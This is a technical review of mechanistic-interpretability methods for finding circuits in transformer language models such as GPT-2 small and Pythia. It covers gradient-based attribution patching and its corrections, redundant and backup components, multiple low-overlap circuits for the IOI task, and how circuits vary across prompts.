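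Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a first filter and then patch the top-ranked components exactly. In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, this method found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives they tried. The second step reveals any component that the estimate overrated, but it misses underrated components that ranked too low to be patched.

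### Two reasons for a zero

Suppose two components, a and b, produce a behaviour f = min(1, a + b), so the output grows with their sum up to a maximum of 1. Both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

The clean sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change in either component has no effect. Both gradients are therefore 0, and so are both estimated effects. Exact patching gives the same result when it corrupts one input of an OR gate.

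Now suppose a single component produces the behaviour, with f = min(1, 2a). The gradient at a = 1 is again 0, but corrupting a lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the estimate no longer matches the result of exact patching. A researcher can't use the gradient alone to distinguish a component that has a duplicate from one that the behaviour depends on completely.

Attention heads often saturate in the second way. When only one key varies, the head's attention weight on that position is an S-shaped function of a score s:

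weight = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

At s = 5 the weight is 0.993 and the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.0066. If the corrupted key lowers s to −5, the weight falls to 0.007, a loss of 0.987. The linear estimate is 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066, about a fifteenth of the true loss.

Kramár and colleagues correct this in an improved method, AtP\*. It computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the effect of those weights on the rest of the model. For all queries and keys together, this adds less computation than two forward passes. On a test prompt in Pythia-12B, it corrected the scores of most of the underrated attention components. AtP\* still scores duplicates at 0 because it approximates exact patching, which also scores them at 0.

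### Averaging gradients along a route

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) deals with saturation differently, using a method called EAP-IG that is based on integrated gradients. The method runs the model on several mixtures of the corrupted and clean prompts' input embeddings, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the change in u's output.

In the example with two components, a and b rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Each has a gradient of 1 in the first half of the route, where their sum is below the ceiling of 1, and a gradient of 0 in the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so each component scores 0.5, and together they account for the whole output. In practice, the method approximates the average with five blends, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way to the clean prompt. Only the first two are below the ceiling, so each component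 would score 0.4.

EAP-IG can therefore find duplicates that both exact patching and EAP score as 0, because it moves all the components at once and so takes the model through states where neither duplicate is at full strength. Another version of integrated gradients moves one component at a time. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use this version as a baseline because it recovers the exact effect of patching a single head. In the example, b would stay at 1 while a moved, so the output would not change and a would score 0.

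Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The circuits EAP-IG found were at least as faithful as those from EAP, and more faithful on several tasks, although exact patching sometimes did better than both. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a reference circuit and still not be faithful.

EAP-IG scores alone cannot show whether the behaviour would survive the loss of one component, because two additive components with f = 0.5a + 0.5b would also score 0.5 each. The scores also shrink as the number of duplicates grows. If ten components each contribute 1 to the sum, the sum reaches the ceiling after a tenth of the route, and each component scores 0.1. If EAP-IG uses only five blends, even the first is past the ceiling, so all ten components score 0.

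Inactive backups are a more basic problem. Suppose a backup outputs the input signal minus whatever the main pathway has delivered. Its output is 1 − 1 = 0 on the clean prompt and 0 − 0 = 0 on the corrupted prompt. The method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between these outputs, so the backup scores 0 whatever its gradient is. Adding more blends doesn't help, because the backup responds only when the main pathway fails while the signal is still present, and in every blend the two weaken together.

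### Effects that cancel

A component can influence the answer directly and by changing what later components do. If these effects have opposite signs, a small error in estimating one can hide the component. Suppose that corrupting a component has a direct effect of −1.00 and an indirect effect of +0.95, so the true total is −0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total becomes −1.00 + 0.99 = −0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking.

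AtP\* includes a correction for this called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and combines the absolute values of the results:

score = (sum of the absolute estimates) / (number of layers − 1)

Suppose the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer of a 12-layer model. Blocking that layer gives an estimate with magnitude 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.10. This is twice the true effect, but it is large enough to move the component up the list, so that exact patching can measure it properly.

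Cancellation seems to explain some of the errors. Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had badly underrated and GradDrop had restored. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the size of the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so its estimate must have failed for another reason.

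Self-repair also cancels a component's effect, but this cancellation really happens when a researcher patches the component. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that exact patching gives such components a low score, and suggest that GradDrop partly corrects for this by blocking the layers that compensate. This would help detect a component like a name mover, whose loss other heads compensate for, but not an inactive backup.

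Effects can also cancel across prompts. A component that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0. EAP and AtP\* avoid this by taking the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging, which gives 1. But a component that has an effect of 1 on only 5% of the prompts, and no effect on the rest, still averages 0.05. Kramár and colleagues noticed a few such components in IOI that responded only to a particular name.

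To estimate how large an effect AtP\* might still have missed, the paper patches random subsets of the lower-ranked components. For each component, it compares the average effect of subsets with and without that component. This assumes that effects roughly add up, but those of duplicates do not, because the output falls only when both are patched. If each component enters a subset with probability p, a subset that contains one duplicate also contains the other with probability p. At p = 0.1, each duplicate would therefore show an effect of 0.1 times the drop from patching both, instead of the 0 it shows when patched alone. The paper treats such a deviation as a small bias, but it is useful evidence for someone looking for redundant components.

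### Overrated heads in two toy tasks

Gradient scores can also rank redundant components too high, at least compared with single ablations. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each transformer had 20 components: four layers, each with four heads and one MLP. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists eight to eleven.

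The gradient score in this study is the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. Unlike attribution patching, it doesn't account for how much the component's output would change. Ye ranked components by this score and by causal effect, measured as the loss of accuracy after mean ablation. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.72 across nine models for reversal but 0.27 across ten models for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34. In the sorting models, the heads that gradients overrated were mostly in the second layer, and the ones they underrated were mostly in the last.

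In the sorting models, ablating one overrated component lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Ablating a model's overrated components together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss from one component, not with the sum of the losses. The paper's counts average about 3.5 overrated heads per model. If the joint ablation covered all of them, their separate losses would total about 11 points, and the joint loss would be roughly four times that.

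That is still a sizeable interaction effect, and it means the components are overrated only when judged by single ablations. When Ye removed the two most overrated components from the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. The high gradient scores may therefore have been partly right. In the reversal models, where gradients and ablations agreed better, removing the overrated components lowered accuracy by only 10.1 points, compared with 36.4 for the underrated ones.

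The joint effect ranged from 10 points in one sorting model to 73 in another, where accuracy fell to zero. Some of this damage may come from disrupting an early layer that all later layers depend on, rather than from removing duplicates. Ablating random, same-sized groups of early heads, as Gong and colleagues did for GPT-2 small, would help separate these explanations.

The study shows that gradient size can be a poor predictor of causal importance even in very small networks. It can't show how often this happens in language models, or how well attribution patching would have performed on the same tasks. Ye leaves tests on GPT-2 and Llama to future work.

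### A correction for curvature

A straight-line estimate goes wrong when the metric curves between the clean and corrupted activations. Zhang and Wang add the next term of the approximation:

corrected estimate = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, and H is the curvature of the metric with respect to that activation, including its effects through the rest of the network. The correction requires one more backward pass. In three model families, this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the component itself therefore miss most of the error.

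Their clearest example is head 4.11 in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They call it a duplicate-token head, although Wang and colleagues had classed it as a previous-token head. These are its scores among the 144 heads:

| Method | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.404 | 12 |

The correction recovers less than half of the missing effect, but this is enough to change which heads a search would keep. Zhang and Wang used the 20 heads with the largest effects under exact patching as their reference. Attribution patching put 19 of them in its own top 20, and the corrected method recovered all 20.

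The correction can also overshoot when the activation changes a lot. For the five most important heads on the IOI task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. In GPT-2 small, the error fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five.

However, the 20 reference heads come from patching one head at a time, so agreement with them cannot show that a method has found redundant components. A perfect correction would give both duplicates in the example a score of 0, because patching either one alone has no effect. Zhang and Wang also leave out the interaction terms between components. They correctly point out that these terms don't affect the ranking of single components, but these are the terms in which redundancy appears. Even including them would not help in the example, because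 the output is flat around (1, 1) and every curvature term there is 0.

### Redundancy inside an attention head

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) tried to make the backward pass account for one kind of redundancy. Their method, GIM, addresses compensation within a single attention head. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so if a researcher suppresses the weight on one position, the weights on the others rise.

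Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.495 on each of two positions that hold the same useful content, and 0.01 on a third that holds nothing useful. The useful positions together contribute 0.99. If a researcher suppresses one of them, its weight is redistributed to the other two positions, which then have weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The useful contribution therefore falls only to 0.98, whereas suppressing both useful positions reduces it to 0. Because of this redistribution, gradients give each useful position a low score and also underrate the earlier components that led the head to attend there. GIM changes how gradients are calculated for the attention weights so that redistribution no longer hides the importance of these positions and components.

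When Zhang and Wang tested GIM on important heads, it was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Their standard was again exact patching of single heads, so GIM is a poor substitute for attribution patching for estimating single-head effects. The result gives little evidence about whether GIM finds redundant components, because a method that counts them should disagree with single-head patching. GIM deals only with redistribution inside a head, so it does not address a backup in another layer.

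### What the MIB benchmark rewards

Zhang and Wang note that GIM's designers aimed for faithful circuits rather than accurate scores for single components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, measures how faithful circuits are. It ranks a model's edges by a method's scores, builds circuits of several sizes from the top-ranked edges and measures each circuit's performance.

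The benchmark reports two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of recovered performance, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, so lower is better. For CPR, the benchmark selects edges with high positive scores, which tends to leave out components that work against the answer. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CPR of 1.19, EAP-IG 1.83 and the five-step curvature correction 2.24. Scores this high are possible only if some circuits perform better than the full model, so a high CPR does not mean a circuit closely matches the model.

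Both measures reward a method for reaching high faithfulness with few edges, which puts a second copy of a pathway at a disadvantage. Suppose that a and b are duplicates and that c adds a separate contribution:

output = 0.7 × min(1, a + b) + 0.3 × c

The order in which a method ranks the three edges determines the performance of its circuits:

| Ranking | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Average |
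|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| a, b, c | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| c, a, b | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |

Exact patching of single edges scores a and b as 0 and c as 0.3, so it ranks c first. Integrated gradients with many blends score a and b as 0.35 each and c as 0.3, so they correctly rank both duplicates above c. But the ranking with the best average adds b last, after the circuit has reached full performance.

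## Twenty low-overlap circuits for one task

A benchmark that rewards small, faithful circuits does not reward finding a second one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Chen and colleagues therefore penalised their search for reusing edges it had already found. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who sorted edges into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) In GPT-2 small, they found twenty sets of edges with very little overlap, each of which picks the right name in the IOI task almost every time when run alone. It is much less clear that the intact model uses more than one mechanism.

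### A search that avoids its own results

The search looks for a set of edges that can perform the task by itself, which the paper calls a sheaf. Researchers set all edges outside the sheaf to zero. In most circuit tests, the excluded edges instead carry averages or activations from a corrupted prompt, so the circuit's components still receive fairly normal input. With those edges at zero, a sheaf can't use anything from the rest of the model, but its components also receive far less input than they normally do.

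To find a sheaf, Chen and colleagues used an existing method called DiscoGP, which gives every edge an adjustable number. This number, plus some random noise, determines whether the edge is on or off, and training adjusts all the numbers together. The new part is the penalty. In outline, the search minimises

loss = error on the task + cost of the edges kept + overlap with earlier sheaves

A run that reused the same edges would do well on the first two terms but badly on the third, so the search selects other edges if they work nearly as well.

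Chen and colleagues measured success by accuracy, the share of prompts on which a sheaf gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. They used only prompts that the full model gets right. The right name comes first in half of these prompts and second in the rest.

Two of the IOI sheaves had 100% accuracy and an IoU of 4.1%, meaning they shared 4.1% of the edges that either one used. The paper also reports pairs for eight other sets of prompts, which test tasks such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing" or completing the documentation of a Python function. Accuracy in these pairs was at least 91.3%, and the IoU ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

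The researchers then ran the search twenty times for each task, with and without the penalty. These are the results for IOI:

| Search | Edges per sheaf | Accuracy | Edges in all 20 | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random start each time | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| Random start and overlap penalty | 929 | 99.59% | 11 | 7,382 |

Most of the variety comes from the random starts, and the penalty adds a little more. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, with 39 shared edges out of 11,470, but the sheaves averaged only about 80% accuracy on IOI.

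### How different the sheaves are

The overlap between pairs is above chance, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Two random sets of 930 edges from a graph of about 32,000 would have an IoU of roughly 1.5%, so 4.1% is nearly three times the chance level, and the 11.0% for Python documentation is about seven times. The first two sheaves in the penalised series also overlap more than the pair with 4.1%, sharing 213 edges out of 1,654, or 13%.

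Together, the twenty sheaves cover 7,382 distinct edges, about half of the roughly 14,300 that twenty random sets of this size would cover. The search therefore keeps returning to a limited part of the graph, even though it is penalised for reusing edges.

The number of edges found in all twenty sheaves can understate the size of a common core, because an edge is excluded if even one run misses it. Suppose a task depended on a core of 100 edges, and a noisy search kept each of them 90% of the time. Each edge would have a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of surviving all twenty runs, so only about 12 of the 100 would appear in every result. A count of 11 is therefore compatible with a fairly large common core.

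Two sheaves can also share most of their components while sharing few edges. The two IOI sheaves with an IoU of 4.1% each include around 70% of the nodes in the graph, and the IoU of their nodes is 64%. Chen and colleagues point out that their search keeps the number of edges small but not the number of nodes. They conclude that the sheaves differ mainly in how information flows between components.

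### Test order, names and the training target

To check that the variety does not depend on DiscoGP, the researchers tried three older methods. ACDC tests edges one after another, and the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary. When the researchers varied only this order at a fixed threshold, ACDC returned IOI circuits averaging 353 edges. Across the runs, 174 edges appeared in every circuit and 608 appeared in at least one. Zero ablation gave larger and more varied circuits, averaging 2,195 edges, with 302 edges in every circuit and 6,951 in at least one.

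This would be expected if some edges are interchangeable, since ACDC keeps whichever of them it tests last. But edges whose effect is close to the threshold could produce the same variation without any redundancy. With ACDC's usual kind of ablation, about half of an average circuit stays the same in every reordering, so the circuits differ much less than the sheaves do.

EAP, the gradient-based method, has no random element. But when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, say from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, it returned different circuits. The IoU between these circuits fell as they were allowed more edges. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a single mechanism, because the rule for finding the right name is the same whichever names a prompt contains. A simpler explanation is that larger circuits include edges with scores near zero, where tiny changes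 alter the ranking. The EAP circuits also performed relatively poorly on the task, so they are weak evidence that it has several working circuits.

EdgePruning gave the most informative result, because Chen and colleagues ran it with two targets. The task loss only requires the circuit to favour the right answer, while KL divergence requires it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

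| Task | Target | Average edges | Accuracy | Minimum IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | task loss | 320 | 98.7% | 0.064 |
| IOI | full output | 499 | 97.0% | 0.340 |
| Python documentation | task loss | 1,749 | 99.8% | 0.109 |
| Python documentation | full output | 3,428 | 88.3% | 0.344 |

On IOI, the stricter target raised the minimum overlap more than fivefold. The circuits' larger size can't explain this, since random sets of 499 edges would still have an IoU below 0.01.

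A search with a loose target can return many different circuits for a single mechanism. Suppose twenty edges each add 0.2 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. Any one edge alone makes the difference positive and so picks the right name on every prompt. A search that scored circuits by accuracy could therefore return twenty circuits with perfect accuracy and no edge in common, even though the model has one mechanism that adds up all twenty contributions. If the circuit had to reproduce 90% of the logit difference instead, it would need at least 18 edges. Any two such circuits would share at least 16 edges, giving an IoU of 0.8 or more.

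Chen and colleagues interpret the comparison differently, arguing that matching the full output makes the search keep edges unrelated to choosing a name, which makes the circuits look more alike than they are. This could well be part of the explanation, because the full output also includes the probabilities of all the words that aren't names. Requiring each circuit to match the model's logit difference would be a fairer test, since it is stricter than accuracy but still concerns only the two names. Even when the circuits had to match the full output, their IoU was 0.34, far below the 1 expected if the search always found the same circuit.

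### Three edges through a negative head

The 11 edges that all twenty IOI sheaves share turn out to be important. Running them alone, Chen and colleagues still got an accuracy above 90%. They then tried every smaller combination and arrived at a chain of three edges that gets 86.7% right:

input → first MLP → value input of head 10.7 → output

This makes the twenty sheaves look much less independent. Each has about 930 edges, but the 11 it shares with all the others are enough for over 90% accuracy, and adding the other 920 or so raises this only to 99.6%. The sheaves also depend on the shared part. When the researchers removed the three edges from them, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. A search that excluded the three edges found no sheaf for the mixed prompts that was more than 80% accurate.

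The shared edges also help explain why the sheaves appear complete. With a sheaf's edges removed, the rest of the model gets 46% right on average, and the paper treats this as a sign that the sheaf contains what the model needs for the task. But if two sheaves were independent duplicates, the model could still do the task with one of them removed, and instead it fails. Every sheaf includes the same three edges, and cutting only those three in the full model lowers accuracy to 31.2%. The test therefore reveals little about the hundreds of edges in which the sheaves differ.

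It is odd that the chain works, because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a type of head that works against the right answer in the intact model. The paper does not discuss how the chain reaches the right answer, but the chain's wiring and the head's known behaviour suggest the following explanation, which nobody appears to have tested.

The chain supplies only the head's values, so the inputs to its queries and keys are zero. Every position then has the same key, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the whole sentence. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 words and punctuation marks, so each gets a weight of 1/14. "Mary" occurs once and "John" twice. If the head lowers a name's logit by c for each unit of attention, then:

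change for "Mary" = −c/14

change for "John" = −2c/14

logit difference = −c/14 + 2c/14 = +c/14

The chain would thus prefer the right name because it suppresses the other one twice. The advantage is small, but any positive difference counts as a success when measuring accuracy. Accuracy below 100% also makes sense, because the head probably suppresses some names more strongly than others. The chain would choose wrongly whenever one mention of the right name causes more suppression than two mentions of the wrong one.

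If this is correct, the chain solves the task by counting names, using a head that has the opposite effect in the intact model. The prompts that Nainani and colleagues used, in which "Mary" also occurs twice, could test this. The intact model still favoured "Mary" on them by 2.12, but the chain should have almost no preference. With a third "Mary", the chain should switch to "John".

The chain also behaves strangely when researchers cut it in the full model, leaving every other edge in place:

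| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three edges form a chain, so cutting any one breaks it, and cutting a second should have little further effect. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is cut, the head can affect the answer only through the MLP in its own layer and the components of the last layer. Yet also cutting the edge that supplies the head's values lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually scores the wrong name higher.

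Chen and colleagues use these figures to argue that no single edge is indispensable, but they do not explain why two cuts are so much worse than one, and the counting explanation doesn't account for it either. Zeroing the edges may push later components into unusual states, and repeating the experiment with mean ablation would help show whether it does. Until someone explains the pattern, it is hard to draw conclusions from the drop to 31%, including that it accounts for the completeness scores.

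The paper's other argument against a common core is that when the researchers searched the two name orders separately and excluded the three edges, they still found sparse sheaves that worked well for each order. But separating the orders makes the task easier, because if the right name always comes first, a sheaf can succeed by choosing the first name without detecting which name occurs twice. The new sheaves may therefore have solved a simpler problem than IOI.

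### Many subsets with nearly equal sums

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect several circuits, because there are enormously many ways to choose a subset of edges. Suppose each of ten edges adds between 0 and 10 to the logit difference on one prompt. There are 252 ways to choose five of them, and each choice gives a total between 0 and 50. If we divide that range into 250 intervals of width 0.2, there are more choices than intervals. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two choices must fall into the same interval, so their totals differ by at most 0.2.

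The general version replaces the intervals with cells in a space that has one dimension for every output value on every prompt. Two circuits of s edges must share a cell if

number of ways to choose s edges > (2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

Here B is the largest contribution any edge makes, δ is the width of a cell, D is the number of dimensions, and 2sB/δ is rounded up. The proof shows that the two circuits can also have low overlap by counting the subsets that share many edges with any given circuit. If a cell contains more circuits than this count, at least two of them must have low overlap.

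The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The components' outputs add up in the residual stream, with the normalisation layers left out.
- The effect of keeping a set of edges is close to the sum of the edges' separate effects.
- The full model's preferred answer leads by some minimum margin on every prompt, and the circuits' logits differ from the full model's by less than half that margin.

The second assumption is strong for a sheaf, which removes 97% of the edges. It also excludes interactions such as those in AND and OR gates, so the theorem covers only additive contributions and cannot be used to determine whether a model contains duplicates or backups.

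The pigeonhole argument shows that two circuits produce nearly the same output as each other, but both could differ from the full model in the same way. Their agreement with the full model follows from the third assumption, that their logits stay close to the model's. The theorem therefore shows that different faithful circuits exist if its assumptions hold, but it does not show that GPT-2 small satisfies them.

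The counting condition is also hard to meet. In the simplified graph that the proof uses, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and therefore 2¹⁵⁶ subsets. The right side of the inequality is at least 2ᴰ, even with the coarsest cells. With one output value per prompt, the inequality therefore fails for 156 or more prompts. A graph with 32,000 edges has far more subsets, which would raise this limit, but its edges also feed into one another, so their effects are less likely to be additive. The theorem makes it plausible that a large network has many circuits that do equally well on a short test, but it gives less reason to expect this on a long and varied one.

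### Every circuit in a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can count the working circuits directly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors.

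They also tried to explain each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 such explanations each, or more than 45,000 altogether. When they varied the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training the same network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

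Méloux and colleagues found the same thing in a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are small enough to search completely, contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models differ greatly from these networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why.

Their enumeration supports the claim that many circuits can pass a strict test better than the theorem does, because it doesn't assume linearity or rely on a search that might have missed something. But it does not show how different the 85 circuits are. Adding an edge that makes no difference usually leaves a perfect circuit perfect, and the count can include both versions. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of similar small networks, reports that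 simpler tasks lead to a single causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits. It also found that larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly connected with uniqueness. In these networks, at least, having many circuits is compatible with having one mechanism.

### Sufficient alone or used by the intact model

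Chen and colleagues argue that all their sheaves are active while the model runs normally, so the sheaves are not backups like those in the IOI circuit.

The edges of every sheaf are present in the intact model, but a sheaf's accuracy is measured with about 97% of the model's edges set to zero, and backup heads respond to this kind of damage. If a sheaf leaves out the connections from the name movers, the backup heads may write the right name more strongly than they do in the intact model. The sheaf would then succeed because of a change that isolating it caused. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare each component's contribution inside the sheaf with its contribution in normal operation. If the counting explanation is correct, head 10.7 would fail this comparison badly, because its contribution changes sign.

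Other recent work bears on the claim indirectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, conclude from their copying task that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a second circuit that shared no edges with the first. In each of four models, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, deleted its edges and ran EAP-IG again on what remained. The second search found almost nothing, with faithfulness close to zero.

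That result concerns another task, and the paper notes that a backup might still appear with a different objective, different prompts or a much larger set of edges. The test would also miss a second circuit that needs even one essential edge of the first. Similarly, on the mixed IOI prompts, forbidding only three edges stopped Chen and colleagues' search from finding a good sheaf. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a search that is allowed to reuse a few important edges can find many different circuits even when a search without those edges finds none.

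How often alternative circuits appear may also depend on the model's confidence in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternatives were common when confidence was low and less common when it was high. The theorem's margin condition might suggest the opposite, because a larger margin leaves more room for a circuit to deviate without changing the answer. GPT-2 small almost always ranks the right name above the wrong one in IOI, so the twenty sheaves do not easily fit the paper's finding, although groups of neurons and sets of edges may behave differently.

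## Circuits that vary with the prompt

The twenty low-overlap sheaves all came from searches over the same set of prompts. Circuits can also differ from prompt to prompt. A model may use one pathway for some wordings of a task and another for the rest, but researchers usually average over all the wordings before they look for a circuit.

### One prompt in ten

Suppose a model uses a main pathway on 90 prompts and a minority pathway on the other 10, while a minor edge helps a little on all 100. These are the effects on the logit difference:

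| Edge | On the 90 prompts | On the 10 prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pathway | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Minority pathway | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Minor edge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A cut-off of 0.12 keeps the minor edge and drops the minority pathway, which supplies most of the answer on ten prompts.

The usual faithfulness test does not reveal the mistake. The full model scores 1.15 on every prompt. The circuit scores 1.15 on 90 prompts but fails on the other 10, scoring 0.15, so its average is 1.05 and its faithfulness is 91%. A circuit with the minority pathway in place of the minor edge would score 1.0 on every prompt, yet its faithfulness would be lower, at 87%.

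Checking each prompt separately helps, but collecting more prompts in the same proportions doesn't. The circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference on 90 prompts and only 13% on the other 10. Dropping a small additive pathway doesn't produce this pattern, because it lowers recovery slightly on every prompt.

If the prompts split evenly, both pathways average 0.5 and both survive the cut-off, so the search merges them into one circuit. This happened when Rai and colleagues pooled prompts from two tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, addition and a task in which the model has to say which object is in a given box. These are the faithfulness scores:

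| Prompts used to find the circuit | On addition | On boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the boxes circuit, and 2% were in neither. The mixed circuit did well on both tasks because it contained parts of both single-task circuits.

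### Grouping the prompts first

To keep such pathways apart, Rai and colleagues group the prompts by how the model processes them before they extract any circuit. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately, using EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt, and group similar prompts with a standard clustering algorithm.
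4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

In the example with 100 prompts, the ten minority prompts should form their own group, where the minority pathway averages 1.0 and easily passes the cut-off.

The researchers tried this on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four tasks: IOI, boxes, addition and continuing a repeated sequence. For GPT-2 small, they mixed IOI prompts with sequence prompts, using three variants of each. The method split the prompts into seven groups, four with only IOI prompts and three with only sequence prompts. Each group's circuit worked on its own task but scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every group's circuit worked on both tasks.

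Finding seven groups does not show that there are seven mechanisms, because the sequence groups mixed patterns of different lengths and two of the IOI groups contained the same variant, in which letters replace the names. Grouping is more useful than a single circuit mainly because it shows which prompts each set of edges is used for. Higher faithfulness is a lesser benefit, since a merged circuit can already score well on all the prompts.

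A circuit found on one version of a task often works less well on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another variant of the same task. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. They counted a failure whenever the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise, so some failures may be small. Others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

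For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the method always put the two variants into different groups, although the researchers had fixed the number of groups in advance. The resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups showed the pattern in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the method's grouping was not consistently better than a random split, so the method seems to detect strong differences between prompts but not subtle ones.

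### Three kinds of variance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three ways in which results can vary:

- Resampling variance: the circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind.
- Rephrasing variance: the circuit changes when the researcher rewords the prompts.
- Sample-wise variance: a circuit that is faithful on average has very different scores on individual prompts.

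CEAP, a new scoring method based on a quantity called conductance, reduces resampling variance. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one by the change in the activation during that step, then adds the products.

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1.0 in the second. The metric rises with it as far as 0.9 and then stays flat, so the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second:

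EAP-IG: 1.0 × (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

CEAP: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The actual change in the metric is 0.9. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four batches of 1,000 prompts per task. The circuits from CEAP agreed with one another at least as well as those from EAP-IG did. Like EAP-IG, CEAP gives an inactive backup a score of 0.

Sample-wise variance comes largely from a division. Wu and colleagues measure how far the output moves between the corrupted and the clean prompt, both in the circuit and in the full model:

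unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit / change in the model)|

Unfaithfulness is the gap between the change in the model's output and the change in the circuit's, divided by the change in the model's. A gap of 0.2 therefore gives a score of 0.25 if the model's output changes by 0.8, but 20 if it changes by 0.01. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, the score reached about 80. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model's output hardly changed. The effect was also spread over more edges on these prompts, so a circuit of fixed size does leave out a larger share of it, though the division exaggerates the loss.

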